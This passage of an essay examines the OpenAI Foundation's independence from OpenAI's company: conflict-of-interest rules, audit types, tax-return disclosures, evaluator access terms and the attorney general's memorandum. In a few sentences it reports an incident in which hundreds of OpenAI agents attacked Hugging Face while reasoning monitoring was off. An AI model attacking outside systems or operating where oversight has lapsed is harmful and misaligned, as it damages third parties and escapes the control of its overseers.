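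Kolter and Christiano are just enough for a committee, but both would have to agree, since one vote out of two isn't a majority. Both would also have to be free of other conflicts. If the foundation and the company planned a joint laboratory at Kolter's university, Carnegie Mellon, he would have to withdraw too, and Christiano couldn't form a committee alone.

The nine dual directors might not all have to withdraw. The Delaware law covers deals between organizations that share a director, but it doesn't automatically treat that director as "interested". A director is interested if they are a party to the deal, have a material interest in it, or have a material relationship with someone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Sitting on both boards is more likely to impair objectivity in a dispute over money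 than in a joint safety project.

The foundation's board would make the initial judgment, and nine of its eleven members would be judging their own position. A court could later disagree, but only if someone with the right to sue learned about the deal. Courts have had little chance to apply the new rule to charities.

The sample policy is clearer, because it counts pay from a business dealing with the charity as a financial interest. In 2024, related organisations paid Taylor, D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann $140,000 each as directors, according to OpenAI's return. If the company still pays its directors, each one it pays would have to declare an interest in any of its deals with the foundation. A related organisation also paid Kolter $53,494 that year. The foundation should pay its foundation-only directors itself, which would cost it almost nothing.

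More foundation-only directors would solve most of this problem. If four of the nine directors gave up their company seats, as the test for Newman's Own would require, six would serve only the foundation. Those six would be a majority of the board, so Delaware's special committee rule would no longer apply unless some of them had other conflicts. Until then, the foundation could at least let Kolter and Christiano hire their own lawyers and financial advisers for any deal with the company.

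Even six directors who sit only on the foundation's board would face an institutional conflict, because the foundation owns shares in the company. Most policies aren't designed for this. Open Philanthropy's, for example, defined a conflict as one between a person's "private interests" and their official duties. Under that definition, a director with no shares in the company could truthfully declare no conflict and vote for a grant that would save the company $20 million in publicity costs.

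Some American universities have separate policies for institutional conflicts, such as owning shares in a company whose drug their doctors want to test. These universities may ask outsiders to review the trial or have another hospital run it. The foundation could adopt a similar rule for grants that might noticeably affect the company's sales or reputation. An outside panel would assess each of these grants without considering the endowment, and the foundation would publish its reasons if it rejected the panel's advice.

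### Can disclosure make things worse?

People with a conflict of interest often disclose it and carry on. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of such disclosure. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar up close and knew it held between $10 and $30.

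Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimate was too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

| What earned the adviser more money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, with the conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 |
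| A high estimate, with the conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased, raising it by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough. Their estimates were still $1.33 higher than those of estimators who didn't know, and they earned less. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because the estimator had received fair warning.

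Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on what people can do about the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) found similar problems in a second set of experiments. But Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish a dishonest adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict at all. Many who knew they would have to disclose a conflict avoided having one.

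Approving a power contract is very different from guessing the value of coins for a few dollars. Directors have lawyers, can ask for competing bids and may know the conflicted person well. Knowing the person could make the problem worse, because it is awkward to discount a colleague's advice in front of them. So the experiments are better evidence that disclosure can backfire than of how often it does in boardrooms.

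They do suggest that a conflicted executive should give the board facts in writing and leave the recommendation to someone else. The board should also be able to impose a penalty, such as cancelling a contract if an insider hid an interest in it. Publishing interests may do more good than disclosing them privately to colleagues, because it gives people a reason to sell a troublesome stake before anyone asks about it.

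### Signs that a policy works

A log of recusals is the easiest evidence to publish. The foundation could list the date and subject of each recusal, who withdrew, the conflicting interest, and whether they left before the discussion or only before the vote. It could wait a year to publish entries about confidential deals. Readers could then compare the log with known conflicts. If the foundation and the company had negotiated over staff and data all year and no dual director had ever withdrawn, the policy would be either very weak or unenforced.

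A long log can be a bad sign, though. A director who has to withdraw from a third of the board's decisions is probably the wrong person for the job, and the foundation should ask them to give up either the outside interest or their seat.

Refused or renegotiated deals are stronger evidence because they show that the policy can make an insider lose a deal or accept worse terms. If OpenAI's board had turned down a Helion investment because the price was too high, or the foundation had refused to fund something that the company should have paid for, publishing that decision would be more convincing than many signed yearly statements. A policy may never have stopped a deal because all the proposed deals were good. Outsiders could judge this better if the board also published the alternatives it considered, such as the price of electricity from other suppliers.

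The log should also name the people who took over the decision. Altman testified that others were in the room during the Reddit negotiations, but their presence does little to make the decision independent if they worked for him. Brockman owns almost $30 billion of OpenAI and has deep financial ties to Altman, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). If Altman withdrew from a decision and Brockman made it instead, OpenAI could record a proper recusal even though Brockman was not independent.

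## What can a published audit show, and what can it not?

A recusal log contains only what the foundation enters in it. If a conflicted director stayed for a vote and the secretary left that out, a reader couldn't tell from the log. An outside examiner who compared the log with minutes, calendars and emails might find out. But accountants don't make this comparison in the audits charities usually publish, so a foundation can truthfully call itself audited even if nobody has checked whether it is independent.

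### Four kinds of examination

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gives $5 million to a charity that teaches small businesses to use AI. A director whose own firm sells AI training stays in the room for the vote, although the foundation's policy requires them to leave.

In a financial-statement audit, an accountant would check that the board approved the grant, that the money reached the charity and that the foundation recorded it in the right year, and the grant would pass. In a compliance audit, the examiner would compare the minutes with the policy and report a violation.

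Under agreed-upon procedures, an accountant carries out a list of checks settled in advance with the client and reports the findings without giving an opinion. If one check was to read the minutes for the 20 largest grants and note who left the room, the accountant would report that nobody left for the vote on an AI training grant, but not whether anybody should have. A governance reviewer might ask why someone with a related business was voting on AI training grants at all.

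| | What the examiner tests | Standard | Who usually hires the examiner | What usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial-statement audit | Whether the accounts contain serious errors | Accounting rules | The board or its audit committee | The accounts and a short opinion |
| Compliance audit | Whether people followed certain rules | A law, contract or written policy | The board, a funder or a regulator | Often nothing, unless a law or contract requires it |
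| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the items on the list | None beyond the list | Whoever wants the checks | Often nothing |
| Governance review | How the board works and whether that suits its purpose | A code of good practice or the reviewer's own criteria | The board, or nobody if critics do it themselves | Anything from a summary to a full report |

Published compliance audits are already common among charities that spend large amounts of US government money. A charity that spends at least $1 million of it in a year generally must hire an auditor to check whether it followed the rules attached to that money, and most of the reports go into a public database. No equivalent law requires an audit of whether a charity favoured an affiliated company.

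Agreed-upon procedures are cheaper, but whoever writes the list of procedures can leave out an awkward subject. Outside critics avoid that problem by choosing their own questions. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the foundation had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The critics could count the directors who sit on both boards, but they had no minutes to show how those directors behaved. Their verdict also depended on accepting Paul Christiano's appointment as meeting the requirement for another foundation-only director, which is the looser of two possible readings of the rules.

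A compliance audit is the best of the four for testing independence because the examiner compares private records with a fixed standard. But the audit can only be as strict as that standard, and OpenAI's promise of "robust" policies is too vague to serve as one.

### What accounting rules require on related-party deals

US accounting rules require an organisation to disclose its important transactions with related parties, which include affiliated organisations, directors, senior managers and their close families. The notes to the accounts must describe the relationship and the transaction, and give the amounts involved and any money still owed. Ordinary pay is exempt, but the rules do cover transactions in which no money changes hands. A charity must also normally put a value on free work by an affiliate's employees. The value of the work done by staff whom the company supplies free to the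 OpenAI Foundation should therefore appear in the foundation's accounts, which would help outsiders judge how heavily it depends on the company.

If a charity and its businesses publish one combined set of accounts, transactions between them can disappear. One member's income is the other's cost, so the accountant cancels them out, and the rules don't require the notes to mention the deal. A combined audit of OpenAI could be flawless and still omit what the company charged or gave the foundation. Outsiders should therefore ask for the foundation's separate accounts.

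Even full disclosure of related-party deals would leave out most of the ways a grant can help the company. Suppose the foundation gives a charity $1 million and the charity spends $200,000 of it on ChatGPT subscriptions. The charity isn't related to the foundation, so the grant isn't a related-party transaction. The foundation isn't a party to the subscription contract, so the purchase isn't one either. The auditor could give a clean opinion (one without objections) even if every grantee did the same.

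The size of the endowment makes the audit opinion even less informative. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead a reader, and for an organisation that mainly holds investments, they often start with a threshold of about 1% of its assets. For a foundation with $167 billion, that is $1.67 billion, or roughly 40 times what it gave away in 2025. A sensible auditor would use a much lower threshold for grants, but would still be checking whether the foundation reported its spending correctly, and a foundation can correctly report a self-serving grant.

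### What OpenAI's tax returns disclose

US charities must give copies of their three most recent Form 990 returns to anyone who asks, so the form is often the best governance document an outsider can get. The charity answers the form's questions itself, and nobody audits the answers. The table gives the main answers from the returns OpenAI filed for its nonprofit for 2023 and 2024.

| Subject and place on the form | 2023 | 2024 |
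|---|---|---|
| Directors at year end (Part VI, line 1) | 3, all independent | 9, of whom 8 independent |
| Family or business ties among directors and senior staff (line 2) | None | None |
| Conflict policy monitored and enforced (line 12) | Yes, by a yearly reminder | Yes, by yearly forms and Audit Committee oversight |
| Documents open to the public (line 19) | Only what the law requires | Only what the law requires |
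| Accounts (Part XII) | Audited, combined with affiliates | Compiled or reviewed, not audited |
| Total revenue | $5.36 million | $691,271 |
| Grants | $2.64 million | $7.61 million |
| Business deals with insiders (Part IV, line 28) | None | None |
| Dealings with related organisations (Schedule R) | $3.02 million in three categories | Three categories, with no amounts |

A "yes" on conflict policies can mean little. OpenAI ticked the same box in 2023 and 2024 to report that it "regularly and consistently" monitored and enforced compliance. In 2023, the board's secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. The process improved in 2024, when directors and officers also had to complete a disclosure form and a committee oversaw the policy.

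The count of independent directors doesn't show that their financial ties to related organisations grew. None of the outside directors received any pay in 2023. In 2024, related organisations paid the eight independent directors a total of $971,226, more than the nonprofit's total revenue. They were still labelled "independent" despite the fees. The label describes only the year in question, and one of the eight, Fidji Simo, joined OpenAI's management in 2025.

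OpenAI reported no business relationships among its directors and senior staff in either year. The form's definition excludes ordinary purchases on terms open to the public, which may explain why firms run by directors could buy from OpenAI without OpenAI having to report a relationship. But two people who direct the same business normally have a business relationship under the form's instructions. Most of the foundation's directors have sat together on the board of OpenAI Group since October 2025, so OpenAI should report business relationships for 2025. If it doesn't, that would be a reason to trust its other answers on the form less.

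The question about insider deals covers only the charity's own deals with directors, their relatives and businesses in which they hold more than 35%. It would not cover OpenAI's energy agreement with Helion if OpenAI's business, rather than its nonprofit, signed the contract. Sam Altman's stake in Helion also seems to be just under a third, so the question might not have covered the agreement even if the nonprofit had signed it.

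A grant to Carnegie Mellon University shows a similar gap. OpenAI reported giving the university $950,000 for AI safety research in 2024. Zico Kolter, who runs a department there, joined the nonprofit's board that August. OpenAI could still answer that it had made no grants to directors or organisations they control, because Kolter doesn't control the university. The grant may have had nothing to do with him, since OpenAI had invited applications the previous December and the University of California, Berkeley, received the same amount. But the return doesn't show when OpenAI chose Carnegie Mellon, whose laboratory got the money or whether Kolter took any part, which a compliance auditor could probably find out in a day.

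The list of grants is more useful for asking whether the company would have paid for the same work anyway. The nonprofit gave $1 million to an organisation called Meridian Prime for the "AI Safety Fund", which is the name of the pool that OpenAI supports with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. If this was OpenAI's contribution to that pool, charitable money paid for a commitment that the public associated with the company. Another $4.9 million, or nearly two-thirds of the year's grants, went to "Superalignment" research, which was also the name of a research team at the company. These grants paid for safety research at universities, which is a proper use of charitable money, but the return can't show whether the company would otherwise have paid for it.

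In its entries on related organisations for 2023, the nonprofit reported leasing $2.43 million of facilities, equipment or other assets to OpenAI Global, then the main operating business. It also reported $535,966 in expenses that the business reimbursed and $62,675 in shared employees. Yet it reported no rental income that year. Perhaps it held a lease in its own name and passed the whole cost on, which would leave no income to report. A financial-statement audit is a good way to check explanations like this.

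For 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported receiving services and reimbursements from related organisations and sharing facilities with them, but it gave no amounts. Charities can leave out small transactions, so the omission may be proper. The nonprofit also reported sharing no paid employees, although its treasurer did paid work for both it and a related organisation. OpenAI may have counted that arrangement as a service rather than as sharing an employee.

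The largest conflict of interest barely appeared in the 2024 return. The nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million and no investments, although its stake in the business was worth about $130 billion ten months after the year ended. There may have been good accounting reasons to leave out a stake that was so hard to value, but someone judging the nonprofit by its balance sheet would have taken it for a small charity.

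The 2025 return closes that gap, but news of it came only on 1 December 2026, according to Slashdot. If a director had broken the conflict policy in January 2025, outsiders would have waited almost two years for even an indirect sign of it. The answers to check first in the new return are those on business ties, the audit and dealings with the company, because the restructuring should have changed all of them.

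### When California requires an audit

California law explains why the nonprofit's accounts were audited for 2023 but not for 2024, so the change need not be cause for alarm. Under the state's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, most charities that must report to the attorney general need an independent audit in any year when their revenue, excluding some government money, reaches $2 million. The nonprofit's revenue was well above that threshold in 2023 and well below it in 2024. It still hired an accountant to compile or review its 2024 accounts. In a compilation, the accountant puts the client's figures in order without checking them. In a review, the accountant also asks questions and looks for figures that seem wrong.

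The Act covers the OpenAI Foundation even though it is a Delaware corporation, because it operates from San Francisco and must report to California. The foundation almost certainly passed the threshold again in 2025. It started the year with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants, so it needed at least $27 million more unless it left many grants unpaid. An audit for 2026 is even more likely, because the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments by December.

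The Act also requires a charity that needs an audit to make its audited accounts available to the public within nine months of the end of its financial year. For 2025, that deadline was 30 September 2026. OpenAI's answer on line 19 obscures this requirement, but "only what the law requires" should include the foundation's audited accounts, and a journalist or researcher can ask for them. They would be especially useful for checking how OpenAI valued shares that have no market price.

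A charity above the threshold must also have an audit committee. The president, the treasurer and other staff can't sit on it, which rules out Altman. Anyone with a material financial interest in a business that deals with the charity is also barred. The company supplies the foundation with staff and technology, so the second rule should exclude any director who owns a significant amount of OpenAI stock. It is less clear whether a director's fee from the company would count as a material interest.

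The foundation could avoid that argument by appointing Kolter, Christiano and one or two outsiders, since the Act allows committee members who aren't directors. But the committee only recommends an auditor, and the full board, which has a majority of dual directors, chooses one.

### How to audit the foundation's independence

An audit of independence would start with rules specific enough for two auditors to agree on whether someone had broken them, such as "A dual director may not discuss or vote on a grant to test OpenAI's products." A rule like "Avoid conflicts of interest" is too vague for that.

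Kolter and Christiano could choose the auditor, ideally from firms that have done no work for the company in the past three years. A nonrenewable five-year contract would give the firm less reason to please anyone. The board should be able to end the contract early only if it publishes its reasons. Because the two directors would be choosing someone to examine their own decisions, the foundation could let the attorney general reject their choice.

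The auditor would need at least four kinds of record:

- **Minutes and attendance records**, to see who was present when the board discussed each grant.
- **Recusal logs and conflict forms**, to compare what directors declared with their known jobs and investments.
- **Rejected applications**, with the reviewers' scores and the reasons staff gave.
- **Messages between the company and the foundation**, to see whether anyone at the company tried to influence a grant.

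The auditor should copy these records directly from the foundation's systems. If staff prepare a folder for each grant, they can leave out an embarrassing email without forging anything. The auditor should also check the list of grants against bank payments, because a grant missing from the list can't be sampled.

An auditor could best test for bias by examining rejected applications. The auditor could remove the names from 50 of them, mix them with 50 successful ones and send them all to outside reviewers. If the reviewers thought the rejected proposals on harms from ChatGPT were as good as the successful proposals on other subjects, the foundation would need to explain why it turned them down. This wouldn't prove that the company had interfered, since staff may have had other good reasons, such as an existing grant for similar work.

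Messages could provide the most direct evidence. An email from a company executive asking the foundation to delay a study until after a product launch would be very hard to explain innocently. Finding no such emails would be much weaker evidence of independence, because people can talk by phone, and dual directors can know what the company wants without writing to the foundation. Staff may also write fewer messages if they know an auditor will read them, a drawback of the audit that interviews with current and former staff would only partly offset.

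OpenAI could also withhold some messages as confidential legal advice. Courts allow this because clients, including charities, need to be able to ask their lawyers whether they have broken the law. The auditor could at least report how many messages the foundation withheld and which grants they concerned.

### Who controls what the auditor publishes

AI companies have recently tried letting outsiders examine their private records and publish their findings. These outsiders assess the safety of AI models, but the terms of their access are a useful guide for auditing a foundation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and stated that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

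EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that the company can't veto publication.

A company can remove much of the evidence from a published audit even if it can't veto the conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

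Readers know about these redactions only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them. METR could also report whether its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know where they are doing so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic on one point, which is some evidence that its right to publish is real.

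OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with its four assessors also let the company ask for delays. An assessor has the right to refuse, but may find it hard to do so if it hopes for continued access.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | Suggested audit of the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes? | METR | The assessors | The auditor |
| What can be redacted? | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Confidential information | Applicants' personal details, unpublished research and security details |
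| Who controls redactions? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The auditor, after hearing the foundation's objections |
| What about delays? | No veto over publication | OpenAI can ask for them | Publication 60 days after the foundation sees a draft |

The foundation has a much weaker case for secrecy than an AI company. A competitor could profit far more from a description of how Anthropic trains its models than from the minutes of a meeting about Alzheimer's grants. The audit contract can therefore allow far fewer redactions. It should also adopt METR's term requiring the auditor to state whether any conclusion rests on evidence that readers can't see.

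METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The foundation would have to pay an accounting firm to audit it. A fixed fee, with most of the money set aside before the work begins, would stop the board from punishing a harsh report by cutting the payment.

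### How many grants to check

Auditors often check a sample, and a small sample can easily miss a small number of bad grants. Suppose the foundation makes 200 grants in a year, 4 of them break the rules, and the auditor picks 30 at random. The chance that the first bad grant is outside the sample is 170 in 200. If it is, the chance that the second is also outside is 169 in 199, and so on. The chance of missing all four is:

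(170 × 169 × 168 × 167) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.52

The auditor therefore has about a 48% chance of finding at least one bad grant. The table shows how this chance changes with the sample size and the number of bad grants.

| Grants checked out of 200 | If 1 broke the rules | If 4 broke the rules | If 10 broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 41% |
| 30 | 15% | 48% | 81% |
| 50 | 25% | 69% | 95% |
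| 100 | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 150 | 75% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four rule-breaking grants, the auditor would need to check 105 of the 200 grants. Finding no violations in a sample of 30 is weak reassurance, because even if 17 of the 200 grants had broken the rules, the auditor would have slightly more than a 5% chance of seeing none of them.

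These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every violation in the files. If the auditor can spot a violation only half the time, perhaps because the important conversation took place by phone, the 48% chance falls to about 27%.

A random sample works well when violations could be in any grant, but an auditor checking for conflicts of interest involving the company has a good idea of where to look. Suppose 40 of the 200 grants concern OpenAI's products, customers or critics, and all four violations are among them. A random sample of 40 of all 200 grants has a 59% chance of including at least one violation, while checking the 40 OpenAI-related grants would cover all four. The auditor should also check a random sample of the remaining grants, in case someone at the foundation wrongly classified a grant as unrelated to OpenAI.

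The foundation could probably afford to have every grant checked, so cost isn't a good reason to rely on a sample of 30. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. The same number of hours would allow five and a half for each of 200 grants, though large grants would need more time and small ones less. At $500 an hour, the work would cost $550,000, which is about 0.06% of a $1 billion grant budget.

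### Grants that nobody proposed

An auditor who read all 200 files and every rejected application would still see only the grants that somebody proposed, which is the main limitation of any audit of independence. A programme officer may have a good idea for a study of chatbot addiction and decide not to raise it because Altman sits on the board. A researcher may read a call for proposals about improving chatbots and conclude that a study of their harms has no chance of being funded. Neither breaks a rule or leaves a file, so the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

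The foundation's staff could create some of the missing records by logging informal enquiries from researchers, including the ones they discouraged, and writing down which fields they considered before choosing a programme. The auditor could interview people who have left the foundation and survey researchers who thought about applying. People who left on bad terms may exaggerate, and disappointed researchers may blame politics when their idea was weak, so the auditor should check whether people who don't know each other give the same account.

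Another approach would be to ask outside experts what the foundation should fund before they see what it does fund. Suppose a panel of psychologists, doctors and computer scientists listed the 20 most valuable studies of AI's effects on teenagers, and 8 of them could plausibly hurt OpenAI's sales. If the foundation then funded 6 of the other 12 and none of those 8, the pattern would be suspicious, because a foundation picking 6 of the 20 at random would avoid all 8 only about 2% of the time. Foundations don't pick at random, and other funders may already have paid for some of the studies. But the staff would have to explain why they passed over those eight, and an auditor couldn't get that explanation from the foundation's files if it kept none on those studies.

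## What can outsiders verify about the OpenAI Foundation?

Nobody has published an audit of the OpenAI Foundation's independence, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's announcements, legal agreements, court testimony and government inquiries. These sources show that the foundation has real legal power over the company, but much less about how it uses that power.

### Which evidence to trust most

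An organisation's own statement is the weakest evidence, because it is easy to make and the organisation chooses what to leave out. Taylor wrote in October 2025 that the foundation "controls the for-profit business". That is true in the sense that the foundation can appoint the company's directors, but it doesn't show whether the foundation ever disagrees with them. Mission statements are even less informative. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company and has no charity above it, so a company can make that promise without being independent of its shareholders.

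A published contract, charter or policy is better evidence. Outsiders can compare it with what people do, and a court can sometimes enforce it. But it may be vague or out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to update it. In September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework still didn't mention that OpenAI was now two organisations, or that the foundation's safety committee could stop a release.

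An outside test is stronger still if the examiner can see private records and publish the results. OpenAI has agreed to tests like this, but not of its foundation. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors cover its models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

Disclosure compelled by a court or regulator is usually the strongest evidence, because an opponent or investigator chooses the questions and knowingly lying under oath is a crime. But lawyers ask only about what matters to their case, and a precise contract can be stronger evidence than a vague answer under oath. Tax returns are also required by law, but the charity writes its own answers.

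Different kinds of evidence support different parts of the claim that the foundation can stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's announcements show only that it publicly accepts the idea. The memorandum with California's attorney general establishes that the power exists, and Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delays shows that the safety committee has used it. No outside examiner has tested whether the committee would use it if the delay cost billions of dollars.

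### What the attorneys general can see

The memorandum gives California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, several ways to monitor OpenAI, and Delaware's parallel statement contains nearly the same terms. Only paragraph 17 requires public disclosure. It requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards its mission.

The memorandum required OpenAI to publish a benefit report every year, which goes further than Delaware law. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a public benefit corporation must issue such a report to its shareholders and the public every year, but Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The memorandum didn't require the company to use an outside standard or get outside certification, both of which are optional under Delaware law. The company can therefore decide what counts as progress, and it could write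 a full report on its mission without discussing the foundation's independence.

Paragraph 18 requires members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available for private meetings with the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior people from the company must be available every three months, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. An official could ask at one of these meetings why the foundation had never replaced a company director, but neither side has to publish the answer.

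Under paragraph 19, the foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission or an amendment that weakens the Class N shares. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California. The notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but not a veto. These are rare, major events, and a foundation could lose its independence gradually, through its choice of staff and grants, without having to send a notice.

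Paragraph 20 comes closest to an audit. It lets the attorney general hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to review the changes listed in paragraph 19. It doesn't require the foundation to pay for checking whether dual directors had withdrawn from votes on grants.

In paragraphs 22 and 28 of the memorandum, Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI hadn't left out any material facts, and his office stated that it was "solely relying" on information and promises that OpenAI had asserted were accurate. His office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), but the memorandum doesn't independently confirm that what OpenAI told him was true. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that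 his promise not to object no longer held.

None of these paragraphs requires a published audit of the foundation. California law lets the attorney general investigate charities and demand their records, and the memorandum leaves that power intact. Bonta could use it to examine the foundation's minutes and recusals, though he wouldn't have to publish what he found.

### What a point-by-point review could confirm

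In September 2026, Not For Private Gain compared the public record with 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Rating | Number | What the commitments cover |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters, Class N control, the shared mission, publication of the OpenAI Charter, the safety committee's power to halt models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties, charitable assets, the foundation's approval rights, the safety committee's contract with the company, its chair's access to meetings, meetings with the attorneys general, advance notices, training for dual directors |
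| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions, free staff and resources for the foundation, a majority of independent company directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and three company committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second foundation-only director, the first annual report |

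Only a quarter of the commitments got a clear pass, and most of those were easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm that OpenAI is still headquartered in San Francisco and that the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, is still on its website. The rating for the safety committee's power cited Kolter's testimony. Without Elon Musk's lawsuit, that rating might have been a presumption, as eight others were.

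Not For Private Gain had to presume so much because OpenAI keeps the relevant records private. It hasn't published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right over the company's actions, or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Nobody outside the meetings with the attorneys general knows what the participants discussed or how often they met. In other cases, the promise hadn't been tested. For example, the foundation had no known reason to send a 21-day notice.

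"Presumed compliant" therefore means that the reviewers saw no sign of a violation. They would probably have seen none even if OpenAI had quietly broken one or two of its eight promises.

The harsher ratings also depend on inference. Not For Private Gain questioned, because of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, whether the company's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. But directors who consider only the mission can still make mistakes, and managers may not have told them about the danger.

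The rating on staff has a similar weakness. It is based on the lack of any known employees dedicated to overseeing the company, but outsiders can't tell whether the foundation asked the company for safety experts. If it did and the company refused, the company broke its promise. If it never asked, the company may have complied, and the failure was the foundation's, which would reflect worse on the foundation's independence.

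The public record of the Hugging Face attack covers the technology in detail but contains almost nothing about governance. Outsiders know that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, that about 700 of them took part in the attack, and that OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' reasoning wasn't running on those tests. They don't know when anyone first told the safety committee that something was wrong. OpenAI could disclose that date without revealing anything useful to hackers or competitors.

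Two of the ratings need updating. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September, so the commitment to have a second foundation-only director is now met, if new directors count. The deadline for the other undecided commitment is less clear.

### The annual report

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and Not For Private Gain expected the company's first report around the anniversary. No report appeared to be public by early December 2026. OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late, because the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without setting a date for the first, and companies commonly report on a calendar year after it ends. That reading is defensible, but the public could then have to wait until 2027 for the only regular report the memorandum requires OpenAI to publish.

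OpenAI has not yet published an official account of how the dual directors manage their two loyalties. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe actual conflicts between the foundation and the company and the decisions that followed. It also asked whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers, when the safety committee had used its powers, and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

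The group's most useful request may be for OpenAI's definition of "safety and security". The company's directors must consider only the mission on those matters, so a narrow definition would weaken the strongest promise in the memorandum. Suppose the company wants to launch a chatbot that acts as a teenager's friend. Its directors must ignore the expected profit if they treat this as a safety decision, but if they treat it as an ordinary product decision, they can consider the profit and the safety committee may never see the proposal.

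OpenAI could learn from the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's progress in five areas. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei claimed significant progress towards the company's public purpose but wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors.

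OpenAI could let the overseers, Kolter and Christiano, write their own section and promise not to edit it. That is a good idea, but the section would still be part of OpenAI's account of itself. Most of the examples in Amodei's foreword describe useful things people have done with Anthropic's AI, such as preparing reports on an Ebola outbreak more quickly. They don't show whether the trustees have ever made Anthropic do something it didn't want to do.

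### How accurate is the OpenAI Report Card?

*OpenAI Report Card*, the website that critics published in October 2026, is advocacy. The critics had written to Bonta in May to complain about the board, and they argue that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Their claims are still worth checking because most of them link to a source.

The central claim, that the two boards are almost the same, is correct. OpenAI's own announcements confirm the overlap, and OpenAI defends it.

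OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the summary of its mission on the nonprofit's tax returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported the change, which led to the claim that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission." That claim is only partly right, because the legally binding mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum required that mission to stay the same. Not For Private Gain, which has no reason to favor OpenAI, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Dropping the word may still reflect a change in priorities, but it didn't change anyone's legal duties.

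The website's summary also includes the criticism that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. This contradicts the website's own details, which spread the closures over roughly two years. OpenAI broke up the first team, Superalignment, in May 2024, about 17 months before the restructuring was complete.

Another mistake, more important for the foundation, is the website's claim that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The memorandum instead obliges the company to provide what the foundation reasonably needs, and lets the foundation decide how to equip the committee. If the foundation gave the committee no staff, it might be neglecting its duties, but it wouldn't be breaking a specific promise in the memorandum. The attorneys general could fix this by negotiating a minimum staff for the committee.

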